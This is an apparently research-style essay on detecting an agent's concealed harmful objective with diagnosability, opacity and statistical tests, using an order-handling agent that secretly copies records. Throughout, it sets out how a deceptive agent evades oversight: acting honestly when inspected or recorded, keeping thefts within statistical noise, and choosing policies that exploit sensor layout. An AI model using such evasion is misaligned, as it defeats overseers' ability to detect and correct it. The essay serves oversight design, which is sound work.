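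Narrow instructions generally make a concealed objective easier to detect. In a larger grid, where a robot's moves sometimes go astray, one set of instructions prescribed an almost fixed route. An obedient robot following it reached the harmful square about three times in 100,000, and a robot that aimed to reach the square 30% of the time could not bring the divergence below 2.975. Under looser instructions, an obedient robot reached the square by accident about seven times in 1,000, and the minimum divergence fell to 0.899. With narrow instructions, however, the overseer gives up flexibility, because the agent can no longer choose its own route.

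More seriously, the overseer has to know the harmful goal in advance. In the four-state example, α takes the system to s₁ or s₂ at least 90% of the time, and so to one of them at least 45% of the time. An agent whose real aim was that state would only have to follow its instructions. Goal recognition design is limited in the same way, because it separates only the goals on the designer's list. A ban on copying requires a less specific guess. The firm has to be right that the harm involves copying, but it doesn't need to know which records the agent wants or who would receive them.

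### Choosing where to look

An overseer can also move to where the evidence will be, without restricting the agent. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) introduces the problem with an observer who can place one monitor on a map with two possible goals. Monitoring a square on the best route to both goals reveals little about which goal the agent has, even though the agent will almost certainly cross it. A square on the route to only one goal is informative either way, because if the monitor does not detect the agent there, the other goal becomes more likely.

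In the experiments, the observer and the agent both move around a grid. The observer sees a five-by-five area in front of it, except where obstacles block the view, and knows that the agent is heading for one of three goals. The agent follows a private map of costs, so its route may look inefficient. The observer succeeds if it ends up assigning the true goal a probability above one half. Each figure below comes from 50 trials.

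| Observer's method | Small grid, agent starts near | Small grid, far | Large grid, near | Large grid, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the agent's likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead by simulating possible futures | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two methods learn only from sightings, while the last two keep a probability for every combination of position and goal and update it even when the observer sees nothing. When Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of inference to identical sequences of observations, the kind that also used empty views did better in every setting. Planning ahead added little. On large grids, the planner looked only about four steps ahead, often too few to include a sighting, and simply heading for the most likely position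 did twice as well as the planner when the agent started far away.

All these figures assume that the agent neither knows about the observer nor reacts to it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave agents that are aware of the observer to future work. Those agents matter most to an overseer looking for a concealed objective, because they can take the innocent route until the observer has gone.

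### Probing an agent that may notice

Engineers probe machines by issuing commands and watching the response. Sampath and colleagues note that their procedure can also generate such tests. The modeller starts with every sequence of commands and removes those that would leave the overseer uncertain. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) does this planning in advance for spacecraft. Its "active diagnoser" records, for each state of the overseer's knowledge and each fault, whether some plan of commands would show if the fault is present.

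For the selective agent, the theory yields a test with two orders. The supervisor keeps the first order open until the agent has copied the record, then keeps the second open until the agent has copied again. An honest agent makes the first copy but stops in the second order because it has no permitted step left. A deviating agent can still copy, and in the model it will, because copying is its only possible event. In theory, this makes the deviation diagnosable by the seventh event.

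In practice, the test proves very little. It stops honest work, and a deviating agent can pass it by waiting, as an honest one would. The model omits that option. If the modeller adds an unobservable step that lets the deviating agent wait in D2, the test can no longer distinguish the two kinds of agent. Probing works much better on machinery because a valve does not have the option of waiting.

A similar problem arises when the firm can inspect the destination of a copy in only some orders. An agent that recognises an inspection can send the record to a courier when the firm is checking and to a rival when it is not. Every inspection then finds nothing wrong, however many the firm makes. If the agent cannot tell which orders the firm will inspect, it risks exposure each time it steals a record. Even then, no number of orders guarantees detection, because the inspections might miss every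 theft.

Probes are more dependable when the agent loses something even if it notices them. In one example, the dispatcher assigns the order the agent wants right after an order with a copy. If the agent sees the trap and leaves the record alone, the firm still keeps the record, though it learns nothing about the agent's objective.

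## Weighing evidence when behaviour is random

An overseer that insists on certainty cannot use frequencies as evidence, however unusual they are. To make them usable, the modeller assigns a probability to every step of the automaton. The overseer can then calculate how likely it is to catch a deviation, how often it would accuse an honest agent, and how many orders it has to watch.

### Certain in the end, or nearly certain

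Thorsley and Teneketzis introduced two probabilistic forms of diagnosability in 2005, as Lafortune and colleagues recount. Both allow a deviation to stay hidden for a long time, provided the probability of this shrinks towards zero. In A-diagnosability, the overseer must still end up certain, so it never accuses an honest agent. In AA-diagnosability, the overseer may make mistakes, but it can make them as unlikely as it likes by waiting longer.

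The original definition of A-diagnosability, which *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* restates, requires that for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that, for every deviating run s and every n ≥ N,

Pr(some run in P⁻¹[P(st)] ∩ L lacks h) < ε,

where t is a random continuation of s with n events. In other words, the probability that the overseer is still in doubt n events later falls below any chosen level.

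Suppose the selective agent tosses a fair coin in each order after h to decide whether to copy. The overseer sees c and d, so it becomes certain at the first pair of consecutive copies. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns for ten orders, 144 contain no such pair, so the deviation has a 14% chance of staying hidden that long. After 20 orders, the chance is 1.7%. No fixed deadline guarantees detection, because any number of orders can pass without such a pair, but the agent is A-diagnosable. Detection takes six orders on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* shows that the mean and standard deviation are easy to calculate for the diagnosable part of a system.

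A biased coin changes how long detection takes, but detection still has probability one. If the agent copied in only 10% of orders, detection would take 110 orders on average. In a finite automaton, if every deviating state has a revealing continuation, there are fixed numbers k and δ > 0 such that, from any such state, the probability of a revelation within k events is at least δ. The chance of staying hidden for mk events is then at most (1 − δ)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

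This argument holds for worn machinery and careless thieves but not for an agent that plans, because such an agent can avoid copying in two consecutive orders.

AA-diagnosability covers cases in which no observation is conclusive. Suppose the firm drops the rule against consecutive copies. Honest agents now copy in 10% of orders and deviating agents in 20%, with each order independent of the others. Each copy doubles the odds that the agent has deviated, and each order without a copy multiplies them by 8/9. An overseer who starts at even odds and sees 20 copies in 100 orders ends at about 85 to 1. If the agent is deviating, these odds grow without limit in the long run, but they never prove deviation, because an honest agent could have made any number of copies. This agent is AA-diagnosable but not A-diagnosable.

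Unreliable sensors can have the same effect. In *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia extend both definitions to sensors that sometimes miss an event or mistake it for another. They consider such errors unavoidable in fields such as nuclear energy. If the log of closed orders occasionally loses an entry, the record cdc no longer proves a deviation. But an overseer who knows how often the log fails can still treat cdc as strong evidence, and a dozen such records in a month would leave little doubt.

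### What a program can decide

The stricter form takes more computation to check. In *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*, Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2014) proved that deciding A-diagnosability is PSPACE-complete and found an error in an earlier algorithm meant to decide it in polynomial time. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) corrects the earlier algorithms and shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard. Opacity is hard to test for the same reason.

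AA-diagnosability is easier, even though it involves actual probabilities. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* settles a long-standing question by showing that a program can decide it in polynomial time. It also shows that two similar requirements are undecidable. One is a uniform version of AA-diagnosability, which is stricter about the delay. The other allows a small probability of error when the overseer claims a fault, and Lefaucheux calls it approximate diagnosability in *Accurate Approximate Diagnosis of (Controllable) Stochastic Systems*.

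A program can check whether the error can be made arbitrarily small, but it cannot always check whether the error can be kept to 5%. The first check only has to establish whether honest and deviating behaviour differ in some lasting way, however slight, since any such difference adds up over time. The second has to compare the lowest achievable error with an exact threshold, and for some systems a program can never calculate that error closely enough to know which side of the threshold it falls on.

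Bertrand and colleagues also ask when an overseer can clear honest agents. Their strictest version requires the probability that the overseer is currently in doubt to shrink to zero for honest agents as well as deviating ones. The order-handling agent can never meet this requirement, because it may have just deviated. A looser version considers the whole infinite record. The always-copying agent meets it when the overseer sees c and d, because an honest agent keeps completing orders without copies forever, which a deviating agent cannot do. Deciding whether an agent meets either version is also PSPACE-complete.

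### The chance of exposure and the strength of suspicion

Opacity also has two probabilistic forms. One limits the probability that the overseer ever becomes certain of the secret, and the other limits how confident the overseer can be of it after any observation.

To calculate the first, the modeller runs the random system alongside the state estimator and finds the probability of reaching an estimate that contains only deviating states. Suppose an agent steals for ten orders after h and then never copies again. If it copies with a probability of 50% in each of the ten orders, the overseer of c and d catches it with a probability of 86%. If it copies with a probability of only 10%, the overseer catches it with a probability of 8%. The estimator may be exponentially large, but once the modeller has built it, they only have to solve linear equations.

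A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two runs that look the same. The run with the secret has a probability of 0.99, and the run without it has a probability of 0.01. The chance of exposure is zero because the observer never becomes certain, but the observer can still be 99% confident that the run contained the secret. Another system might reveal its secret completely in one run out of a hundred and leave no trace of it in the rest. The chance of exposure is then only 1%, but the observer becomes certain in that one run, so no limit on belief below certainty holds after every observation.

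A limit on belief is often undecidable, for a reason that goes back to probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton reads a string of symbols, and each symbol moves it to a random next state. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an automaton accepts some string with a probability above one half. The modeller can turn this question into one about opacity:

1. Let the system pick each symbol at random and show it to the overseer.
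2. Move the system to its next state with the automaton's probabilities, out of the overseer's sight.
3. Declare the accepting states secret.

After the overseer sees a string, its belief that the system is in a secret state equals the probability that the automaton accepts that string. No program can therefore check whether this belief ever exceeds one half, because it would have to decide whether the automaton accepts any string with probability above one half, which is undecidable. The problem remains undecidable even if deviation is permanent, because the system can wait for a final visible symbol and deviate only then, if it is in an accepting state.

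The test for ordinary opacity always ends because the number of estimates is finite. But a belief assigns a probability to each state, and there may be infinitely many possible beliefs. If the overseer will see at most a fixed number of events, the modeller can check every possible record, though the number of records grows exponentially with their length.

### A limit on every statistical test

An overseer watching one agent needs to know how much evidence a given number of orders can provide. A test can raise a false alarm about an honest agent or miss a deviating one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Karabag and colleagues use to choose instructions that expose disobedience, limits how small the two error rates can be together.

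Let N(x) be the probability that an honest agent produces the record x, and D(x) the probability that a deviating agent does. The divergence KL(N‖D) is the average of ln (N(x)/D(x)) when the agent is honest, so it measures how strongly the record favours honesty on average. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Whatever the test does on seeing x, it is wrong for one of the two kinds of agent. The false alarm rate plus the miss rate is therefore at least Σ min(N(x), D(x)).
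2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ min(N, D) × Σ max(N, D) ≥ (Σ √(N·D))². The second sum is at most 2, so Σ min(N, D) ≥ ½ (Σ √(N·D))².
3. The sum Σ √(N·D) is the average of √(D/N) for an honest agent. An average is never less than the exponential of the average logarithm, so this sum is at least exp(−½ KL(N‖D)).
4. Squaring this gives: false alarms + misses ≥ ½ exp(−KL(N‖D)).

This is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. It holds for every possible test, and it remains true if you swap N and D in the divergence.

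For the agents that copy independently in 10% and 20% of orders, the divergence per order is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.0367.

The divergences of independent orders add up, so after n orders the false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least ½ exp(−0.0367n). This bound stays above 10% until n reaches 44 (ln 5 / 0.0367, rounded up). With fewer orders, no test can have both a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate.

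The number of orders needed is considerably higher, because each step of the derivation loosens the bound. Stopping after step 2 gives a stronger limit, ½ × 0.98ⁿ, which rules out a total error of 10% before 80 orders. The best test needs about 135. If the overseer raises the alarm at 20 or more copies in 135 orders, it accuses about 5% of honest agents and misses about 5% of deviating ones. The divergence is still useful because it is easy to calculate and can rule out some plans, such as judging agents after 30 orders, before anyone designs a test.

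### How much an agent can hide in the noise

An agent that doubles its rate of copying gives itself away within a few hundred orders. A more careful one would add only a few copies to the normal number. If honest agents copy with probability p and the deviating agent with probability p + ε, the divergence per order for small ε is about

ε² / (2p(1 − p)).

Because ε is squared, halving the excess cuts the evidence per order to a quarter. The lower limit on total error is at least 10% as long as the divergence over all n orders is at most ln 5, or about 1.61. With p = 0.1, that requires nε² to be at most about 0.29, so the number of extra copies, nε, is at most about 0.54 √n.

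| Orders | Copies expected from an honest agent | Extra copies within the limit | Extra copies per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 54 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 540 | 0.54 |

The square root comes from random variation in how honest agents behave. The number of copies an honest agent makes in 10,000 orders has a standard deviation of 30, so 54 extra copies are less than two standard deviations. With a hundred times as many orders, the standard deviation is only ten times as large, so an agent can hide only ten times as many thefts.

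As before, the limit understates how much the agent can take. With 54 extra copies in 10,000 orders, the best test still has a total error of about 37%, and the agent could take about 100 before the error fell to 10%. That number also grows with the square root of the number of orders. An agent that has to stay hidden for longer can therefore take more in total, but its rate of theft per order must fall towards zero. This is a much tighter restriction than the ban on consecutive copies, which let the selective agent copy in every second order indefinitely.

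The square-root limit holds only if every extra copy looks like one an honest agent might have made. Suppose the log records destinations and the extra copies go to a rival firm, where honest agents never send copies. A single such copy then proves that the agent is not honest, and the overseer misses the agent only if it never sends one. If the agent has the same small probability of sending such a copy on each order, an average of 2.3 such copies over all its orders is enough to bring the total error down to 10%, whether it handles a hundred orders or a million. A better sensor can therefore improve detection more than any number of additional observations.

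### What the limit leaves out

The limit weights false alarms and misses equally and ignores how rare deviation is. If one agent in 1,000 has deviated, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents will flag about 50 of them along with the one that deviated. That could justify a closer look at all 51, but hardly justifies dismissing any of them. For most flagged agents to have deviated, the overseer would need a false alarm rate below one in 1,000, which requires observing many more orders.

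Like the ban on consecutive copies, the limit restricts how many records the agent can take but not how much harm each one does.

The worked figures assume that the overseer knows the honest rate exactly. An error of half a percentage point in that rate shifts the expected number of copies in 10,000 orders by 50, almost as much as the careful agent adds. The figures also assume that the agent deviated before its first order and spread its thefts evenly. If it deviated halfway through, only the later orders carry evidence. If it stole in bursts, the overseer could detect the thefts from their pattern even when the total was not enough to reveal them.

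The agent may not need any extra copies. If it sends 50 of its 1,000 copies to a rival instead of a courier, and the log shows only the number of copies, the divergence is zero and the overseer can do no better than guess from the log. The overseer would need other evidence, such as complaints from customers whose documents never arrived.

### Measuring the overseer's remaining uncertainty

The divergence compares two ways of behaving. Another measure, conditional entropy, describes how uncertain an observer remains about a secret Z after seeing the record Y:

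H(Z|Y) = −Σ p(z, y) log₂ p(z|y).

H(Z|Y) is measured in bits. For a yes-or-no secret, it is 1 if the observer is always left at even odds and 0 if the observer always knows the answer. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is only about 0.08, although the system is perfectly opaque in the ordinary sense. The information leaked is the uncertainty before the observation minus the uncertainty after it.

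Unlike ordinary opacity, this measure, H(Z|Y), treats certainty that the secret is false the same as certainty that it is true. It also limits how well the observer can guess. For a yes-or-no secret, if the observer's best guess is wrong with probability e, then H(Z|Y) is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

*Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024) tests how uncertain an agent can keep an observer about a secret while still earning a required reward. A robot moves around a six-by-six grid for ten steps, sometimes drifting sideways, and must collect a minimum reward by visiting certain cells. Four sensors cover different areas, and each has a 90% chance of reporting the robot when the robot is in range. The observer sees only these reports but knows the layout and the robot's policy. In one experiment, the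 secret is whether the robot ends in one of several secret cells. In the other, it is which of the four corners the robot started from.

The 2025 paper used a similar grid with twelve steps and five sensors that were less reliable, reporting the robot 70% of the time. When the secret concerned the starting point, the robot began in one of three cells outside every sensor's range.

| Experiment | Secret | Greatest possible uncertainty (bits) | Uncertainty the robot preserved (bits) |
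|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Whether it ended in a secret cell | 1 | 0.930 |
| 2024 | Which of four corners it started in | 2 | 0.329 |
| 2025 | Whether it ended in a secret cell | 1 | 0.888 |
| 2025 | Which of three cells it started in | 1.58 | 1.01 |

The robot met its reward target in all four cases. It hid its final position so well that even an observer who knows the policy must guess wrong at least 34% of the time (0.930 bits of uncertainty). It did this by moving in and out of the sensors' ranges, which reduced its reward somewhat because it could not stay on a rewarding cell. Its starting point was much harder to hide in 2024, possibly because each corner produced its own distinctive sensor reports. The better result in 2025 fits this explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

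An agent that knows where the sensors are and how they fail can hide far better than one that just behaves erratically. In the 2024 experiment, Shi and colleagues compared their policies with ones that trade reward for more random actions. The latter left the observer's uncertainty about the final position below 0.4 bits at every setting, and the more random ones also missed the reward target. In a further test in 2025, the secret was how far an agent had progressed through a task on a seven-state network. The observer's best guess was wrong 38.4% of the time against the planned policy and about 20% of the time against policies that only added randomness.

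The 2024 paper also points out that the same calculation can be used for the opposite purpose, to find policies that leave an observer as little uncertainty as possible. It suggests this for AI and robotic systems that work with people.

Memory also helps an agent hide. The 2025 paper proves this with a small example in which an agent has two steps and can wait or move at each. Moving takes it to one of two places with equal probability, and it stays there. Each place has a sensor that reports the agent with probability 1/2 at each step, and the secret is whether the agent ends up in the first place. An agent without memory can't tell whether it has already waited, so it must use the same probability of moving at both steps. It can preserve at most about 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the secret. An agent with memory can wait once and then move, which exposes it to a sensor for only one step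 and preserves 0.5 bits.

That figure averages two outcomes. Half the time a sensor reports the agent and the observer learns the secret for certain, and otherwise the observer sees nothing and is left with even odds. A high conditional entropy therefore does not protect an agent from occasional exposure, and an overseer who can watch many such agents, or the same one many times, will sometimes catch one.

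## When the model of the agent is wrong or missing

Every test, deadline and alarm for the order-handling agent depends on the table of steps that describes the agent. If the table is missing a step, the firm may accuse an honest agent or trust a deviating one.

Suppose honest agents copy in two consecutive orders once every 10,000 orders, because two urgent requests happen to arrive together. A firm that handles 10,000 orders a day would wrongly become certain of a deviation about once a day. Later evidence cannot clear the accused agent, because every estimate after the record cdc contains only deviating states.

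Whether the firm notices its mistake depends on how it models deviation. An honest agent that copies twice in a row and then stops copying gives the record cdcdd. No run of the always-copying agent fits this record, so the estimate becomes empty and the firm learns that its model is wrong. If the model includes the selective agent, the same record looks like a thief who has paused, so the firm does not discover the error.

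A deviating step that the model omits is harder to discover, because the agent's record looks normal and there is no false accusation for the firm to investigate. For example, if the agent can type a customer's details into a note that goes out when the order closes, the sensors register only an ordinary d. The model of the always-copying agent still passes the test with a deadline of seven events, but an agent that uses the notes never sets off the alarm.

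### Which way it is safe to err

A model of the agent can describe honest behavior too narrowly or too broadly, and the same is true of its description of deviating behavior. The verdict the firm wants to rely on determines which of these errors is safe.

| Verdict on the model | The honest part must contain | The deviating part must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Every deviation shows by the deadline | Every real run, and perhaps others | Every real run, and perhaps others |
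| Some deviation shows | Every real run, and perhaps others | Only real runs |
| No deviation ever shows | Only real runs | Every real run, and perhaps others |
| Some deviation can stay hidden for good | Only real runs | Only real runs |

The first row holds because the model would contain both runs if a real deviating run still looked like a real honest run after the deadline, so it would have failed the test. The other rows follow in the same way. If the firm is unsure whether honest agents can take the step from N6 to N3, it should include the step when it wants a guarantee of detection and leave it out when it wants proof that a deviation is undetectable.

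If the honest part of the model contains every real honest run, a record that no honest run explains proves that the agent is not honest, even if the deviating part is badly wrong. But guaranteeing that an alarm will come also depends on the deviating part. If a very cautious modeller allows any sequence of events after h, a deviating agent can imitate an honest one forever, and the test always fails. Any guarantee of detection therefore requires an assumption about what a deviating agent cannot do.

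### Simplifying a model

Modellers often shrink a large model by merging states. Merging never removes a run, but it can add some. For example, N0 and N4 are both states between two orders. If the modeller merges N0 with N4, N1 with N5, and N2 with N6, the honest agent appears able to copy in every order. The verdict on the always-copying agent then changes from "always shows" to "never shows". This error doesn't make the firm overestimate what it can detect, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on the model to keep a secret.

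Other mergers are harmless. When the overseer sees c and d, the modeller can merge N0 with N1 and N2, N4 with N5 and N6, and D0 with D1 and D2, which leaves five states. The events a and b now lead from a merged state back to itself, so the deviating agent appears able to open orders forever without being seen. The real agent can't do this, so the modeller can delete these loops and count only visible events. The always-copying agent then passes with a deadline of three visible events (c, d and c). After simplifying, a modeller has to check again for hidden loops and dead ends, because many tests assume there are none, as *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) points out.

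Researchers usually justify a simplified model with a simulation relation, which pairs states of the real system with states of the model. Every starting state of the system needs a partner, partners must look the same to the overseer, and the model must be able to match every move the system makes. The model can then produce every record the system can. According to *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), relations of this standard kind can preserve diagnosability but not opacity.

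Zhang, Yin and Zamani (2018), in *Opacity of nondeterministic transition systems*, give an example in which simplifying a model exposes a secret. The original system has four states in a ring, which display 1, 2, 1, 2. It may start in any state, and one of the two states that display 1 is secret. An observer who sees 1, 2, 1 can't tell which of those two the run started from, so the secret is safe. The simplified model merges the states that share a display, which leaves two states, and the one that displays 1 is secret. Each system simulates the other, but in the simplified model the first 1 reveals the secret, because no non-secret state displays 1.

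For secrets about the starting state, Zhang and colleagues add conditions under which opacity carries over from one system to another:

- Every non-secret starting state of the first system has a non-secret partner in the second.
- Every secret starting state of the second has a secret partner in the first.
- Each system can match every move of the other.

These conditions correspond to the "no deviation ever shows" row of the table, with the first system as the model and the second as the real agent. Examples show that opacity can fail to carry over if any condition is missing. For secrets about later states, matching moves must also both enter secret states or both enter non-secret states. In practice, a modeller should never merge an N state with a D state.

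*Incremental Observer Reduction Applied to Opacity Verification and Synthesis* (2018) mentions two independent reports in which simplifying the model greatly reduced the computing time of opacity tests. Opacity is undecidable in general for infinite systems, but it becomes decidable when the system has a suitable relation to a finite model. Requiring an exact match is unrealistic for systems with continuous states, such as vehicles, and *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes relations that allow a tolerance ε.

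### Using data in place of a model

If nobody can write down the agent's steps, the firm can try to learn them from recorded runs. Coppola et al. (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, sample random runs of a fixed length ℓ from an unknown system and build a finite model from them. They give a probabilistic guarantee that the model includes all the system's behaviours, as the first row of the table requires.

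For the order-handling agent, whether a learned model detects deviation depends on ℓ. Suppose the model accepts a record if every stretch of ℓ consecutive visible events in it has occurred in honest work. With ℓ = 2, it accepts cdc, because honest agents produce both cd and dc, so the overseer misses the proof of deviation. With ℓ = 3, the honest stretches are ddd, ddc, dcd and cdd, so the model rejects cdc. Three is the shortest length that suffices for this agent. An agent whose honest rules depend on events further back would need longer stretches, and the number of possible stretches doubles with each added event.

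Guarantees from samples also do not rule out rare behaviour that the samples missed. If honest agents copy in two consecutive orders once in a million orders, the firm would have to watch about three million orders for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025) use the same type of guarantee to estimate the probability that a system stays safe for n time steps. They assume that a finite automaton with inputs and outputs describes the system well enough, and their estimate covers only those n steps.

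For opacity, the data-driven tests grew out of barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that proves no run crosses from permitted states into forbidden ones. *Verification of Approximate Opacity via Barrier Certificates* (2021) applies the idea to two copies of a system running side by side, as in the twin-plant test. One certificate proves opacity and another proves its absence, but a modeller may find neither, which leaves the question unsettled. Yin reports that Murali, Kalat and Zamani have since adapted this approach to use data, but still lists opacity without a reliable model as an open problem in the field.

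Most data-driven certificates require measurements of the full state, which an overseer doesn't have. Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, use only inputs and outputs. They start with a probability distribution over possible systems, update it with the data and sample systems from it. They then look for a certificate that works for one batch of samples and check it on another. A certificate that passes holds for the true system with high probability. The method, which they demonstrate in a simulation, assumes that polynomial equations govern the system and that the initial distribution is reasonable.

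Goal recognition can tolerate more ignorance because it ranks candidate goals instead of proving one. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, lets the modeller mark conditions and effects of an action as merely possible. Twenty such marks allow about a million complete models, so the program doesn't try them all. It looks for landmarks, which are facts or actions that any plan for a goal must include, and checks how many the agent has reached. In tests on problems with information deliberately removed, the adapted methods were fast, and more accurate than the original methods at most levels of incompleteness. The thesis also covers continuous systems whose behaviour a neural network has learned from past observations. Both settings still require a list of candidate goals.

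All these methods assume that the recorded runs are a fair sample of later behavior. A thermostat meets this assumption because it doesn't act differently when it is being recorded. But an agent that knows when the firm is collecting data can behave honestly until the firm has finished. The firm will then have a good model of the agent's honest behavior but will have learned nothing about how it deviates.

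### Agents described by arbitrary programs

The agent may also be a program that the overseer can read in full. The overseer then doesn't need to guess the program's steps, but is limited by Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

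The order-handling agent gives a version of the proof:

1. Take any program M and any input for it.
2. Build an agent that handles orders without copying and, in each order, runs one more step of M in the background.
3. If M ever halts, let the agent copy a record in every order from then on.

This agent copies in two consecutive orders if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could predict this for every agent would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The overseer can wait for the second copy, but if M never halts, no number of orders without copying can prove that it won't start later. Rintanen used a similar construction with a program of limited memory, for which the question is hard but decidable. Without a memory limit, it is undecidable.

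Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI systems and stress that it concerns arbitrary programs. No single method works for every program, but a method may work for all the programs a firm actually uses, or answer "don't know" for some of them. For example, the twin-plant test always gives an answer for the eleven-state agent. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, so that the proof is part of the design.

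Melo and colleagues point out that a standard neural network always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. With 64 bits and a billion checks a second, that would take nearly 600 years. It takes less computation to check each output as the network produces it and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This needs a program that can recognise an unacceptable output, which may be the hardest part. A network run in a loop as an agent is no longer guaranteed to finish, so Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps.

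Even if a program is guaranteed to halt on every input, whether it ever misbehaves can be undecidable unless input size is also limited. For example, a program given an input of length n could run a Turing machine M for n steps and misbehave only if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide for every M whether the program ever misbehaves.

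### How far the limits reach for AI systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem also applies to finite systems. A system that rewrites itself may become any of infinitely many finite systems, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

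This conclusion is too strong. On a machine with fixed memory, every rewritten program is another state of the same machine, so one finite model contains all the rewrites. The question is therefore decidable, though the model is far too large to search. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters only if the system can acquire hardware without limit. The paper also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general system must be general too, and so equally unverifiable. Yet a gate with a handful of states can block a second consecutive copy, regardless of which program the agent runs or how often that program rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita regards such containment as a sacrifice of generality or precision, and it is one, because the gate controls one action and reveals nothing about the agent's objective.

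Großmann (2026) makes a more careful argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which collects results on how hard verification is in the worst case. Checking simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network and EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Großmann also cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations generally cannot certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs.

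Großmann acknowledges that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but considers worst-case analysis appropriate for a general guarantee. That is fair if the guarantee must cover every possible system. But a developer needs to assess only one system and has some choice over its design, so the results are a better argument for designs that are easy to check than for giving up on checking. Großmann's point about scale is harder to answer. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion, so even very good statistical evidence may not be enough.

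*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims more broadly that its impossibility results survive when the overseer tolerates a small rate of error. Deciding exactly whether a failure rate is above some threshold may stay hard, but an overseer who accepts a margin around the threshold can use random sampling. If 299 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, the overseer can reject a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. The main weakness of sampling is that the agent may recognise the test. The paper also presents its barriers as proof that alignment is impossible, but this does not follow from limits on verification, because an agent can be aligned even if nobody can prove it.

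### Deception and confusion

An evaluator who finds misbehaviour may still misjudge its cause. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) distinguishes an agent that misunderstood its intended goal from one that understands that goal but hides a different one. The definitions use mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. H is the intended goal, A is the agent's actual goal, B is its behaviour, and O is 1 during an evaluation and 0 otherwise. In goal drift, or confusion, I(H;A) is low. In deception, I(A;B|O=1) is much lower than I(A;B|O=0), meaning the agent's behaviour reveals much less about its goal during an evaluation.

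Young argues that the two can look alike to an evaluator, who sees only behaviour with O = 1. The paper's example of two robot gardeners only partly supports this. One gardener sincerely believes that its owner wants tulips in hexagons. The other plants the wildflowers its owner likes before each visit and lets grass replace them afterwards. An owner who announced every visit would therefore see tulips in one garden and wildflowers in the other.

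The argument works better for a single incident. If the order-handling agent sends a record to a rival, it may have an outdated address list or it may be stealing, and the log would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the firm could vary whether the agent expects an inspection. A confused agent would send the record either way, while a deceptive one would send it only when it expected no inspection. Young likewise recommends evaluations at unpredictable times.

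The formulas are difficult to apply to one agent. If its goal is fixed, A does not vary, and the mutual information between A and anything else is zero. The definitions therefore describe a population of agents with different goals. Researchers can measure how much one agent's behaviour depends on O, but only with records from times when the agent believed nobody was watching. Young acknowledges that measuring these quantities in large language models remains a substantial challenge, and proposes starting with a simple simulated agent that earns a secret reward only outside evaluations.

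### What access to internals would change

Formally, looking inside the agent can add a sensor. If that sensor registered h itself, the overseer would know of the deviation immediately. The selective agent would become diagnosable. So would an agent whose concealed objective never changed its behaviour, which sensors on a, b, c and d alone could never make diagnosable. The overseer could also clear honest agents, since the absence of a signal would prove that h had not occurred.

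A real sensor of this kind would make mistakes. Suppose it signals on 90% of orders from deviating agents and 5% of orders from honest ones. Each signal multiplies the odds of deviation by 18, so three independent signals multiply them by 5,832. But if the sensor is reacting to a harmless peculiarity of this agent, the errors are not independent, and three signals may be little more evidence than one.

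The firm would also have to know which internal pattern corresponds to h. Young considers extracting high-level goals from a system's internals a significant challenge, though tools that trace or probe its internal states might help. Until extraction improves, a firm that relies on an internal sensor risks misinterpreting the agent's internal states instead of mismodelling its behaviour.

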